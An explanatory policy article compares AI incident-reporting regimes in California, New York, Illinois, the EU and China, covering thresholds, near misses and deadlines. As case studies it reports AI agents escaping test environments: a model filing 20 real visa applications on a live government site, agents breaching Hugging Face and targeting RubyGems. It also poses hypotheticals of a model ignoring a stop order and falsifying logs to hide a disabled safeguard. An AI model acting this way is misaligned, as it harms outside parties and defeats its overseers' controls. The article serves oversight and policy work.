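# Mandatory and voluntary AI incident reporting: design, compliance costs and First Amendment objections

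## What AI incident reporting is, and who now requires it

AI incident reporting is the practice of telling a government agency, other developers or the public that an AI system has caused harm or nearly did. The idea comes from airlines, hospitals, nuclear plants and drug makers, which have reported accidents and close calls for decades, some because the law requires it (mandatory reporting) and some because a scheme invites it (voluntary reporting). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found only two jurisdictions, China and the European Union, with mandates covering general-purpose AI (systems that can perform many different tasks) as of July 2025. California's mandate took effect on January 1, 2026, and those of New York and Illinois follow on January 1, 2027.

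### What a report is for

People who design AI incident reporting schemes usually want reports to serve one of two purposes, learning or accountability. If a developer explains how a safeguard failed, that developer and its competitors can learn from the report and fix the weakness before it hurts someone. Accountability means finding out who was responsible for a harm and making them correct it or pay for it.

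A single scheme could in theory serve both aims, but Wei and Heim found that few do, because the two aims call for opposite designs. If a regulator that can fine companies also invites them to volunteer their mistakes, any company that does so hands over evidence for its own fine. Companies therefore have good reason to keep quiet, and the regulator learns little. Candor increases the legal risk, because a useful report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly the same information. Doctors seem to reason this way. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians expected to report more incidents if courts could not obtain the reports, though a stated intention is weaker evidence than a change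 in behavior.

The usual solution is to separate reporting for learning from reporting for accountability. In US aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration regulates the airlines, but it gave its best-known voluntary reporting scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Confidential reporting for learning does nothing for a person whom an accident has already injured, so it cannot simply replace reporting for accountability.

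### From hazard to harm

Schemes also differ in how early a problem should be reported. Wei and Heim divide the path to an accident into stages, and an episode that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026 illustrates how those stages are connected. Anthropic was testing a model by having it fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August.

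A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Here it was a model that would look for another route when the assigned one failed, running in a test setup with access to the open internet. Wei and Heim call the moment when a hazard meets the outside world a "situation". In this case, that happened when the practice form failed while the model could reach the live one.

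A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but, through luck or a safeguard, did not. The 20 filings fit that description because the State Department processed none of them and said that the model had never compromised its systems. If officials had acted on an application that carried a real person's details, for example, that person might have ended up with a false record, which would have been a harm event. Wei and Heim use "incident" for near misses and harm events, and "issue" for hazards and situations.

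The line between a near miss and a harm event depends on what counts as harm. Bogus filings, for example, arguably do some harm already because they waste officials' time. Three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, avoided this problem in voluntary guidance published the same month. They defined a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. Hoefer thinks the visa filings look a lot like a control incident. If so, they were not a near miss under the guidance, which reserves that term for events that create a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. "Near miss" can therefore mean either that someone was nearly hurt or that an AI agent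 nearly compromised its operator's controls.

The case for collecting near misses rests mostly on how far they outnumber harmful incidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harm event. A scheme that covers only deaths and serious injuries therefore misses most of the incidents it could learn from. The hospital figures include only incidents that staff chose to report, and we don't know whether AI failures follow the same ratio, but the ratio would have to be very different in AI for the argument to fail.

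### Seven design choices

To compare reporting schemes, Wei and Heim reviewed the literature and then examined nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They identified seven choices that anyone building a scheme has to make.

1. The goal, which is learning or accountability.
2. Who reports, and to whom. Users, victims, employees, outside researchers and companies all see different things. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product complained to the retailer or service provider 81% of the time and to a government agency 10% of the time, so an agency that waits for the public to write in will miss a lot.
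3. The type of event. In a safety incident the AI system harms people or property. In a security incident an outsider attacks the AI system. A rights incident involves harm such as discrimination.
4. How far the risk has materialized, from hazard through situation and near miss to harm event.
5. Whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary.
6. How much anonymity the reporter gets. An open scheme reveals the reporter's name, a confidential one restricts who may know it, and in an anonymous one nobody but the reporter does.
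7. What the recipient does next: share the information with others who can use it, disclose it to the public, audit the company, or take regulatory action.

Mandatory schemes mostly cover severe harm events and require companies to report to a regulator under their own names. Voluntary schemes more often accept reports of near misses and protect the reporter, and some send reports to a body with no power to punish. A legislature can mix these features. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, recommends making near-miss reports mandatory while piloting safe harbors, which are legal promises to spare a party that reports in good faith some penalty or liability.

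Wei and Heim do not choose between mandatory and voluntary reporting, and they did no cost-benefit analysis. They doubt that developers would learn enough from a mandate alone, because severe events are rare and knowledge of the smaller ones is scattered among many people. They also doubt that AI companies would volunteer much information, because the companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details of their models.

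### The hybrid proposal

The main alternative to a purely mandatory or purely voluntary reporting system is a hybrid of the two. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues for a hybrid with three channels. A law would require organizations to report certain incidents, usually to an agency. A voluntary channel would accept reports of incidents the law doesn't cover, and a citizen channel would be open to the public, including journalists and watchdog groups.

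Each channel would make up for a weakness in the others. Dixon and Frase found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced records that nobody could properly compare. The US government had already moved from voluntary cybersecurity standards toward mandates in selected areas. For citizen reporting on AI, Dixon and Frase found only two organizations actively collecting incidents, and Wei and Heim later judged that such public databases often lack the information needed to learn from an accident.

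Having several channels can fragment reporting, as has happened in US cybersecurity. Wei and Heim report that 22 federal agencies run at least 45 cybersecurity incident-reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. Dixon and Frase propose that one authority set a minimum standard for what every report contains, which individual agencies could then adapt to their own field. They call this "federated", though it is fairly centralized. They also propose a standard way of classifying incidents and an independent agency to investigate the significant ones, as transport safety boards do for crashes.

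The proposal addresses the complaint that any single channel collects too little information. It does less to resolve the conflict between learning from incidents and holding companies accountable for them. If the agency that receives voluntary reports can also punish companies, they still have the same reason to stay silent, however many channels there are. A hybrid scheme would need to stop information from passing between its channels, or offer a safe harbor to companies that report.

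### Three duties that debate often merges

AI transparency laws can impose three different duties on a company: reporting events to an agency, publishing information, and assessing risk. People arguing for or against "transparency" often conflate them. In the visa episode, reporting would mean telling an agency that a model had submitted 20 forms to a live website, and on which dates. Publishing would mean posting an account of the episode, or of the company's safety practices, on its website. Assessing would mean judging how likely the company's models are to evade their controls again and how bad the result could be.

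California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets three requirements for frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, a defined set of events, to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Each must also publish a transparency report with every new model, covering matters such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit the risk of a catastrophe.

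SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its own method for assessing catastrophic risk, follow that method, and summarize the results, but it doesn't prescribe any particular test. The developer must include the summary for a model it releases in its public transparency report, and must send summaries of risks from models it uses internally to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

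New York's law follows the same pattern, and Illinois adds a yearly outside audit from 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules and examines its internal controls, and so judges the company more than the danger of its models.

These differences matter legally in the United States, where courts are more lenient toward laws that compel plain facts than toward laws that compel opinions. An incident report is mostly factual, since an investigator can check the date and events against computer logs, whereas competent experts disagree about forecasts of catastrophic risk. But even an incident report requires some judgment, because the developer has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident.

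The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body of leading AI developers, also warns against confusing incident reporting with information sharing and incident response. It worries that a mechanism meant to do all three will be too broad for anyone to act on.

### The regimes now in force or about to be

The state entries in the table come from three closely similar statutes: California's SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, better known as SB 315. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 brought the RAISE Act into line with California's law.

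| Regime | Who must report | Who receives reports | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers whose models are developed, deployed or operating in the state | An office within the Department of Financial Services | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | January 1, 2027 (safety frameworks and audits: January 1, 2028) |
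| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk | European AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | August 2, 2026 on paper; most high-risk duties start on December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
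| China, Interim Measures on generative AI | Providers of generative AI services | The "relevant departments in charge" | August 2023 |

The duty to report in the three states does not depend on the revenue test. California's statute places the duty on every frontier developer, although *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as a duty for large frontier developers.

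In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems through a regulation known as the AI Omnibus, and it is unclear how much a provider must report under Article 73 before those duties begin. "High-risk" is the Act's label for systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement, and for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 as the date for systems built into products. The postponement covers most of the obligations in Chapter III of the Act, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026)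 shows the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026 unchanged, except for provisions with their own dates. The postponement does not affect the general-purpose models under Article 55.

China's reporting rule differs from the others because illegal content triggers it. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that discovers such content to stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities (Convergence Analysis, 2024). The content may have nothing to do with an accident, so the duty only partly overlaps with what safety researchers mean by incident reporting.

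The United States has no general federal equivalent. A developer that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone, according to a September Reuters explainer, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Other laws cover some cases. Public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents that matter to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain personal data leaks. A White House task force has since demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately.

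A breach in July 2026 tested several of these regimes. During an internal evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents built on the company's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both companies disclosed the breach publicly within days, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites it as evidence that the rules on sharing such information need to improve. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to GovAI, but California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

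## Which events must be reported

The Hugging Face breach fell below California's reporting threshold, but OpenAI reported it in the EU. Both outcomes depend on how each law defines a reportable event, often on a single qualifying phrase.

### California's four categories

The critical safety incidents that frontier developers must report under SB 53 fall into four categories, in the statutory text that CounselStack reproduces:

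1. Weights. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds.)
2. Catastrophe. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. Loss of control. A frontier model escapes control, and death or bodily injury results.
4. Deception. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it doesn't count.

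Under this definition, theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control must be reported only once they have killed or injured someone. A single minor injury is enough. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody was physically harmed as a result, the definition would not require a report.

The catastrophe category has a much higher threshold. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control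 of its developer or user.

It is unclear whether a developer must report when such a risk materializes only in part. Suppose that a model helps someone release a nerve agent in a crowded station, and ten people die where thousands could have. The developer must report if this counts as harm from a risk that materialized. But the statute could also be read to mean that a risk of mass casualties has not materialized until there are more than 50 casualties. The wording permits either reading, so a developer that would rather not report could rely on the second.

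The deception category is the only one in SB 53 that requires no harm, which makes it the closest to a near-miss trigger. It is still narrow, because it covers only deception directed at the developer. A model that lies to a customer or openly ignores a restriction doesn't qualify. The developer must also judge whether the behavior demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, and its own engineers may disagree about that.

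California's legislature chose to narrow which events must be reported. *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a September hearing, lists the changes made to meet opponents' concerns, including one that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that actually result in harm. The analysis describes the reporting mechanism as a way to track "severe or high-risk events", but after that change, high-risk events that cause no harm are reportable mainly under the deception category.

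California's whistleblower law defines "critical safety incident" slightly differently. In the text on FindLaw, the weights category also covers property damage, and the definition applies to foundation models with no computing threshold. The law protects staff whose job is to manage the risk of these incidents, so the definition affects which employees are protected, but it doesn't widen what the company must report.

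### New York and Illinois

The current New York text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), has the same four categories in almost the same words. The original version of the RAISE Act was much wider. CounselStack's *§ 1420. Definitions* preserves its definition of a "safety incident", which included four kinds of event that required no injury:

- a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested;
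- the theft, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorized use of a frontier model.

Each type of event counted only if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The evidence requirement would have excluded most trivial events but included serious near misses. The March 2026 amendments replaced the whole definition with California's.

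New York and California differ on when the duty to report begins. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), it begins when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. In California, it begins when the developer discovers the incident, according to the reporting provision on CounselStack. A company in New York therefore can't postpone its duty by putting off a formal finding, while California's wording leaves more room to argue about when discovery happened.

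The Illinois act, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, is modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) finds that all three states use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident.

### The EU's serious incident

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), an AI incident or malfunction qualifies if it leads, "directly or indirectly", to any of these outcomes:

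- death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU rules cover many events that the state laws miss. If someone dies after following a chatbot's bad medical advice, the EU may require a report. The states don't, because no one stole the model's weights, the model didn't escape control and no more than 50 people died. But the states would require a report of a minor injury caused by loss of control, while the EU covers harm to health only if it is serious.

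Disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible to be reportable, so a two-day blackout that engineers fully repair might not count. A breach of fundamental-rights obligations does not have to be serious to be reportable. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has criticized it for causing confusion.

On September 26, 2025, the Commission issued draft guidance on Article 73, the reporting duty for high-risk systems, which tries to clarify the word "indirectly". Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) sets out its examples: a patient is harmed after a clinician relies on an AI system's wrong analysis of medical data, a bank refuses a loan because of a flawed AI assessment, and qualified applicants lose out because an employer uses a discriminatory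 AI tool to select candidates. In the Commission's view, all three would be reportable, even though a human decision came between the AI's output and the harm.

That is a broad reading of causation, but the draft would narrow the duty elsewhere. In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure under the EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive, companies would use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. They would report everything else under the sector's own rules.

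The first objective in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. But the definition of a reportable incident, though broad about causes, requires a harmful outcome, so authorities get their first report after someone has already died, lost property or suffered a breach of their rights. They could still notice a pattern after a few such reports and prevent the next case.

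### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes it. The provision uses the same term, "serious incident". The Commission's draft guidance does not address this provision, but Latham & Watkins suggest that companies can use the guidance as a reference point.

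Fischer and Presta report that the Commission's non-binding guidelines for general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed a voluntary code of practice for these models and so committed to reporting cyber incidents.

Unlike the Act, the code also mentions near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, identifies three measures that refer to them. If serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's systemic risks are no longer acceptable, the company must fully reassess its safety framework. They are also grounds for updating the report it keeps on the model, and the company must draw on information about them when it identifies systemic risks. The code requires the company to report serious incidents to the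 AI Office, but not near misses.

### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

In the July 2026 breach, OpenAI's models left a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Nobody died or was injured.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The statutory definition largely supports Snow:

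| SB 53 category | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Little: the breach was of Hugging Face's systems | Death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | The models acted outside OpenAI's control | Death or bodily injury |
| Catastrophe | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
| Deception | The evaluation tested hacking, so the exception for tests of deception probably doesn't apply | Clear evidence that the models deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls |

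Deception is the only category that leaves much room for argument. OpenAI staff described the breach at a security conference on August 5, and in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters infers from their presentation that concealment was not the main problem. If so, the models mostly broke the rules openly, which SB 53 treats more leniently than breaking them in secret.

The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but their current wording would lead to the same result. New York's original definition probably would have covered the incident, because the models did something no user had requested, OpenAI's controls failed, and an autonomous attack on another company is fairly good evidence of an increased risk of something worse. On November 30, Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the states' reporting threshold.

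OpenAI filed a report in the EU, but that doesn't show that the AI Act required one. Fischer and Presta think the breach arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident, since it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The point about property is the easiest to dispute, because the Act gives no figure for "serious" harm. The Commission's guidelines on cybersecurity breaches also support reporting.

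A company that is unsure whether an event must be reported has good reasons to file anyway. The code of practice states in a recital that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and Hennis notes that the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover. A company therefore risks much less by filing an unnecessary report than by withholding a necessary one. California's definition leaves less doubt about this kind of event, so a company has less reason to file as a precaution.

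However, OpenAI doesn't file a report every time. Independent security researchers say its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May 2026. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had sent no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* infers that the company may be reading the duty fairly narrowly, and adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. Soares says the Act required OpenAI to report the RubyGems episode, which seems too confident given that uncertainty. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI formally reported another episode, in which its agents took over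 a German wiki.

Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the inquiry covers both OpenAI and Anthropic and concerns agents that hacked outside organizations. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning the two companies about safety incidents in late November. The Office evidently thinks the Act may cover such events, but it has not yet established that it does.

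### Whether the EU Act applies before release

The EU duty may not apply because OpenAI had not released the models, which is a bigger doubt than how much harm was done. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing and development" of AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service.

Küsters interprets the Act's reporting rules as not covering the breach, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, which is the situation Article 2(8) describes. Küsters adds that Article 55(1)(c) applies to providers of models already on the market.

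Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reaches a similar conclusion from the Act's definitions, without relying on the exemption. A "general-purpose AI model" does not include a model used for research, development or prototyping before it goes on the market. A "provider" is someone who places a model on the market under their own name. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use. If a company has never offered a model to anyone, the model is not a general-purpose AI model under the Act, and the company is not its provider. The reporting duty therefore does not apply, even if Article 2(8) turns out to be narrower than it looks.

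Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue instead, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, that the breach was reportable, though they warn that future incidents may not be. Officials and other lawyers have offered several arguments that also support treating the breach as reportable.

MLex (2026) reports that the exemption explicitly excludes real-world testing, but finds it unclear how the provision applies when a model escapes from a test that was supposed to be contained. Models that break into a live platform are operating in the real world, but the exclusion seems to be written for companies that choose to test a product outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not choose to do so.

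The Commission told MLex that a company might place a model on the market just by using it internally, including in the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did. It said it would assess each incident case by case. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. The Commission's reading would answer the definitional argument, since a company that uses its own model would then be its provider. But it stretches the ordinary meaning of "market" and leaves companies unsure whether they are covered. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach "is not enough for legal certainty".

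The Commission also told Soares that providers' duties to assess and mitigate a model's systemic risks run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If reporting follows the same timetable, an incident during training could be reportable. But this statement may describe only models that eventually reach the market. It makes sense for the duties to start early for those models, but it is less clear that a developer has any such duties for a model it never intends to release.

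The wording of Article 55(1)(c) may support a simpler argument for reporting. The duty falls on the provider and concerns "relevant information about serious incidents". The quoted words don't require that the incident involve a model the provider has released. OpenAI already offers powerful models in Europe, so one could argue that it must report as the provider of those models, whichever model was involved in the incident. But it would be odd for the Act to exempt an experimental model from its rules and then cover it through a duty attached to a different model.

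According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by Andrš, an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". This makes the dispute harder to avoid, because a research model that nobody planned to sell is about the clearest case for the exemption. The Commission would have an easier case if the model were an early version of a commercial product.

The reading that excludes the breach looks somewhat stronger on the text alone, but it is hard to defend as policy. Developers run their most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities before release, so a testing exemption excludes some of the events regulators most need to know about. Küsters, who thinks the gap exists, wants the Commission to close it and points out that aviation investigators cover test flights as well as certified operations. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns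 on AI risk, told MLex that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent leaves its controlled environment. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have yet to agree on how the AI Office can use its powers before a model's release.

California's SB 53 covers unreleased models, which the EU rules may not. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 as soon as it starts training a frontier model, and the state's reporting form must record whether an incident was associated with internal use. A company would therefore have to report a fatal loss of control during an internal test even if it never released the model. However, California mostly requires injury or catastrophe before an incident is reportable, while the EU covers a wider range of harms.

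### Proposals to widen the trigger

Alongside its proposal to make near-miss reports mandatory, GovAI recommended that developers also report incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

Each change would mostly fix a gap in either US state law or EU law. Adding near misses would matter most in the US states, where a dangerous event that injures no one usually goes unreported. Adding training, evaluation and internal use would do little in California, whose law already covers models in development, but would settle the dispute over the Article 2(8) exemption in the EU. A legislature that adopted only one change could easily pick the wrong one. For example, if the EU added near misses but left the exemption as it is, a company could still argue that it didn't have to report an incident involving an unreleased model.

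A law that requires companies to report near misses also needs to define the term to be enforceable. The models in the Hugging Face breach did compromise another company's systems, so the breach was a near miss only in relation to something much worse. A law could define the term by how close an event came to catastrophe, as New York's original wording did by requiring evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Or it could use the "control incident" from the federal agencies' voluntary guidance, which depends on whether an agent compromised its operator's controls and doesn't require a forecast. The federal definition would be easier to apply, since investigators can check logs to see whether a control failed, but it would also cover failures that could never have led to anything serious.

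Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, object to a different part of the trigger, the computing threshold. Their memo responds to the RAISE Act, which has the same threshold as SB 53. They argue that the threshold can't account for AI agents, whose danger depends on how much autonomy they have, where people deploy them and which tools they can use. A smaller model that can browse the web, spend money and run code may do more damage than a larger one that only answers questions.

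Some evidence suggests that the danger is not confined to the largest developers. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. The worm was only a research demonstration, and download counts are weak evidence of how often agents fail. But the worm shows that a threshold based on training computation can exclude models capable of serious harm.

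Open models create a further problem, even above the threshold. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers. A frontier developer in California has to report incidents that it discovers, but it is unlikely to discover much about how other people run its model. Matias and Zhang would therefore spread reporting across the supply chain, to include those who build products from a model as well as its original developer.

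SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving foundation models below its computing threshold. It also lets members of the public submit reports. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from frontier developers but may choose whether to review those from the public. A small company whose AI agent caused a serious accident could report it voluntarily, but would have little incentive to.

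Replacing the computing threshold altogether would make it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law applies to them. A developer can count training operations before it does anything else. Autonomy and deployment context are closer to the source of danger, but they are much harder to measure and can change each time a customer connects a new tool. A legislature could keep the threshold for frontier developers and add a separate duty covering agents that can act on outside systems. This would keep the existing rule clear and address at least some of Matias and Zhang's concerns.

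### The risk of too many reports

The main objection to requiring reports of more kinds of events is that an agency could receive so many trivial reports that it overlooks the important ones. Wei and Heim cite an upper estimate of 300 near misses for every harm event. At that ratio, if near misses had to be reported, ten harm events a year would mean up to 3,000 additional reports for the agency to read.

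AI agents could make this worse, because a developer can run the same model millions of times. Küsters describes a related problem with monitoring agents' written reasoning: a warning sign that appears across millions of runs doesn't reliably show which runs matter. A law that required a report whenever a model tried to get around a restriction could similarly overwhelm an agency. Most such attempts presumably fail inside the test environment and reveal nothing new. Companies' costs would also rise, as a later section explains.

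The seriousness of this risk depends on which trigger a legislature widens. Few companies train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and an agency could discuss with each of them what it wants reported. GovAI's proposals would therefore be manageable if the definition of a near miss included a reasonable severity test. The objection is much stronger against a duty covering the whole supply chain, which could apply to thousands of businesses, many with no safety staff.

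The EU's rules on high-risk systems may bring in many reports without new legislation. If every loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment is potentially a serious incident, a single error in a bank's software could produce thousands of such incidents. The rules would work much better if a bank could report the error once, with the number of people affected, instead of reporting each refusal separately.

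The code of practice suggests that companies could also limit the volume of reports by tracking a wide range of events and reporting only some of them. But a company then decides for itself which near misses reveal an unacceptable risk, and no regulator sees the ones it dismisses. Periodic summaries that list near misses by type and number would help. They could be similar to the summaries that large developers in California already send to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

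One workable rule would require an individual report when a model affects a computer system outside the developer's control without permission. This would cover the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic's visa filings, but not attempts that the test environment blocked. It would miss a model that sabotaged its own developer's safety research, so a law would also need something like California's deception category for events that stay inside the company. Together, the two rules would be far narrower than a duty to report every near miss, and they would have covered the best-known incidents of 2026.

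### Four invented events

The table shows how current rules would apply to four hypothetical events, assuming the New York and Illinois laws are in force. "Article 55" means the EU reporting duty for general-purpose models with systemic risk, and "Article 73" means the one for high-risk systems.

| Event | California, New York, Illinois | EU, Article 55 | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released frontier model that runs a warehouse ignores an order to stop, and a worker suffers a minor burn. | Yes. Loss of control caused bodily injury. | Probably not. The harm to health isn't serious. | Probably not, for the same reason. |
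| During routine internal work, an unreleased frontier model falsifies its logs to hide that it has disabled a safeguard against bioweapons research. Engineers notice before any harm occurs. | Probably yes, as deception, if the behavior demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. | Probably not. No harm resulted, and Article 2(8) may apply. The code of practice would treat it as a near miss. | No. The model isn't a high-risk system on the market. |
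| A hiring system built on a small model rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, and a manager approves each rejection. | No. The model is below the computing threshold. | No. The model doesn't pose systemic risk. | Yes, at the latest once the high-risk duties begin on December 2, 2027. The manager's approval doesn't remove the duty. |
| Criminals use a downloadable model, trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, to attack a hospital's computers. A patient dies during the outage. | No. The laws cover only frontier models, though California encourages a voluntary report. | Only if the model has systemic risk and its provider learns of the attack. | Probably not. The criminals' tool isn't a high-risk system that a provider placed on the market. |

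## What a report contains, who sees it and what follows

A developer has between 24 hours and 15 days to tell the authorities about a reportable event. Suppose a frontier model controls the ventilation in a European factory. When ordered to open the vents, it keeps them closed, and a worker dies from the fumes. The model's developer, which also operates in California and New York, learns what happened on the morning of March 1, 2027. It must report to New York by the morning of March 4, to the EU's AI Office by March 11 and to California by March 16.

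California's deadline is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and New York's is in the reporting section that the New York State Senate publishes. The EU deadlines are in the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
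| New York | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours |
| California and New York, where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the risk | 24 hours |
| EU code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | The same | 5 days |
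| EU code, death | The same | 10 days |
| EU code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | The same | 15 days |

The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority can deal with the danger, such as the police. That may not be the agency that receives ordinary reports, so a careful developer would notify both.

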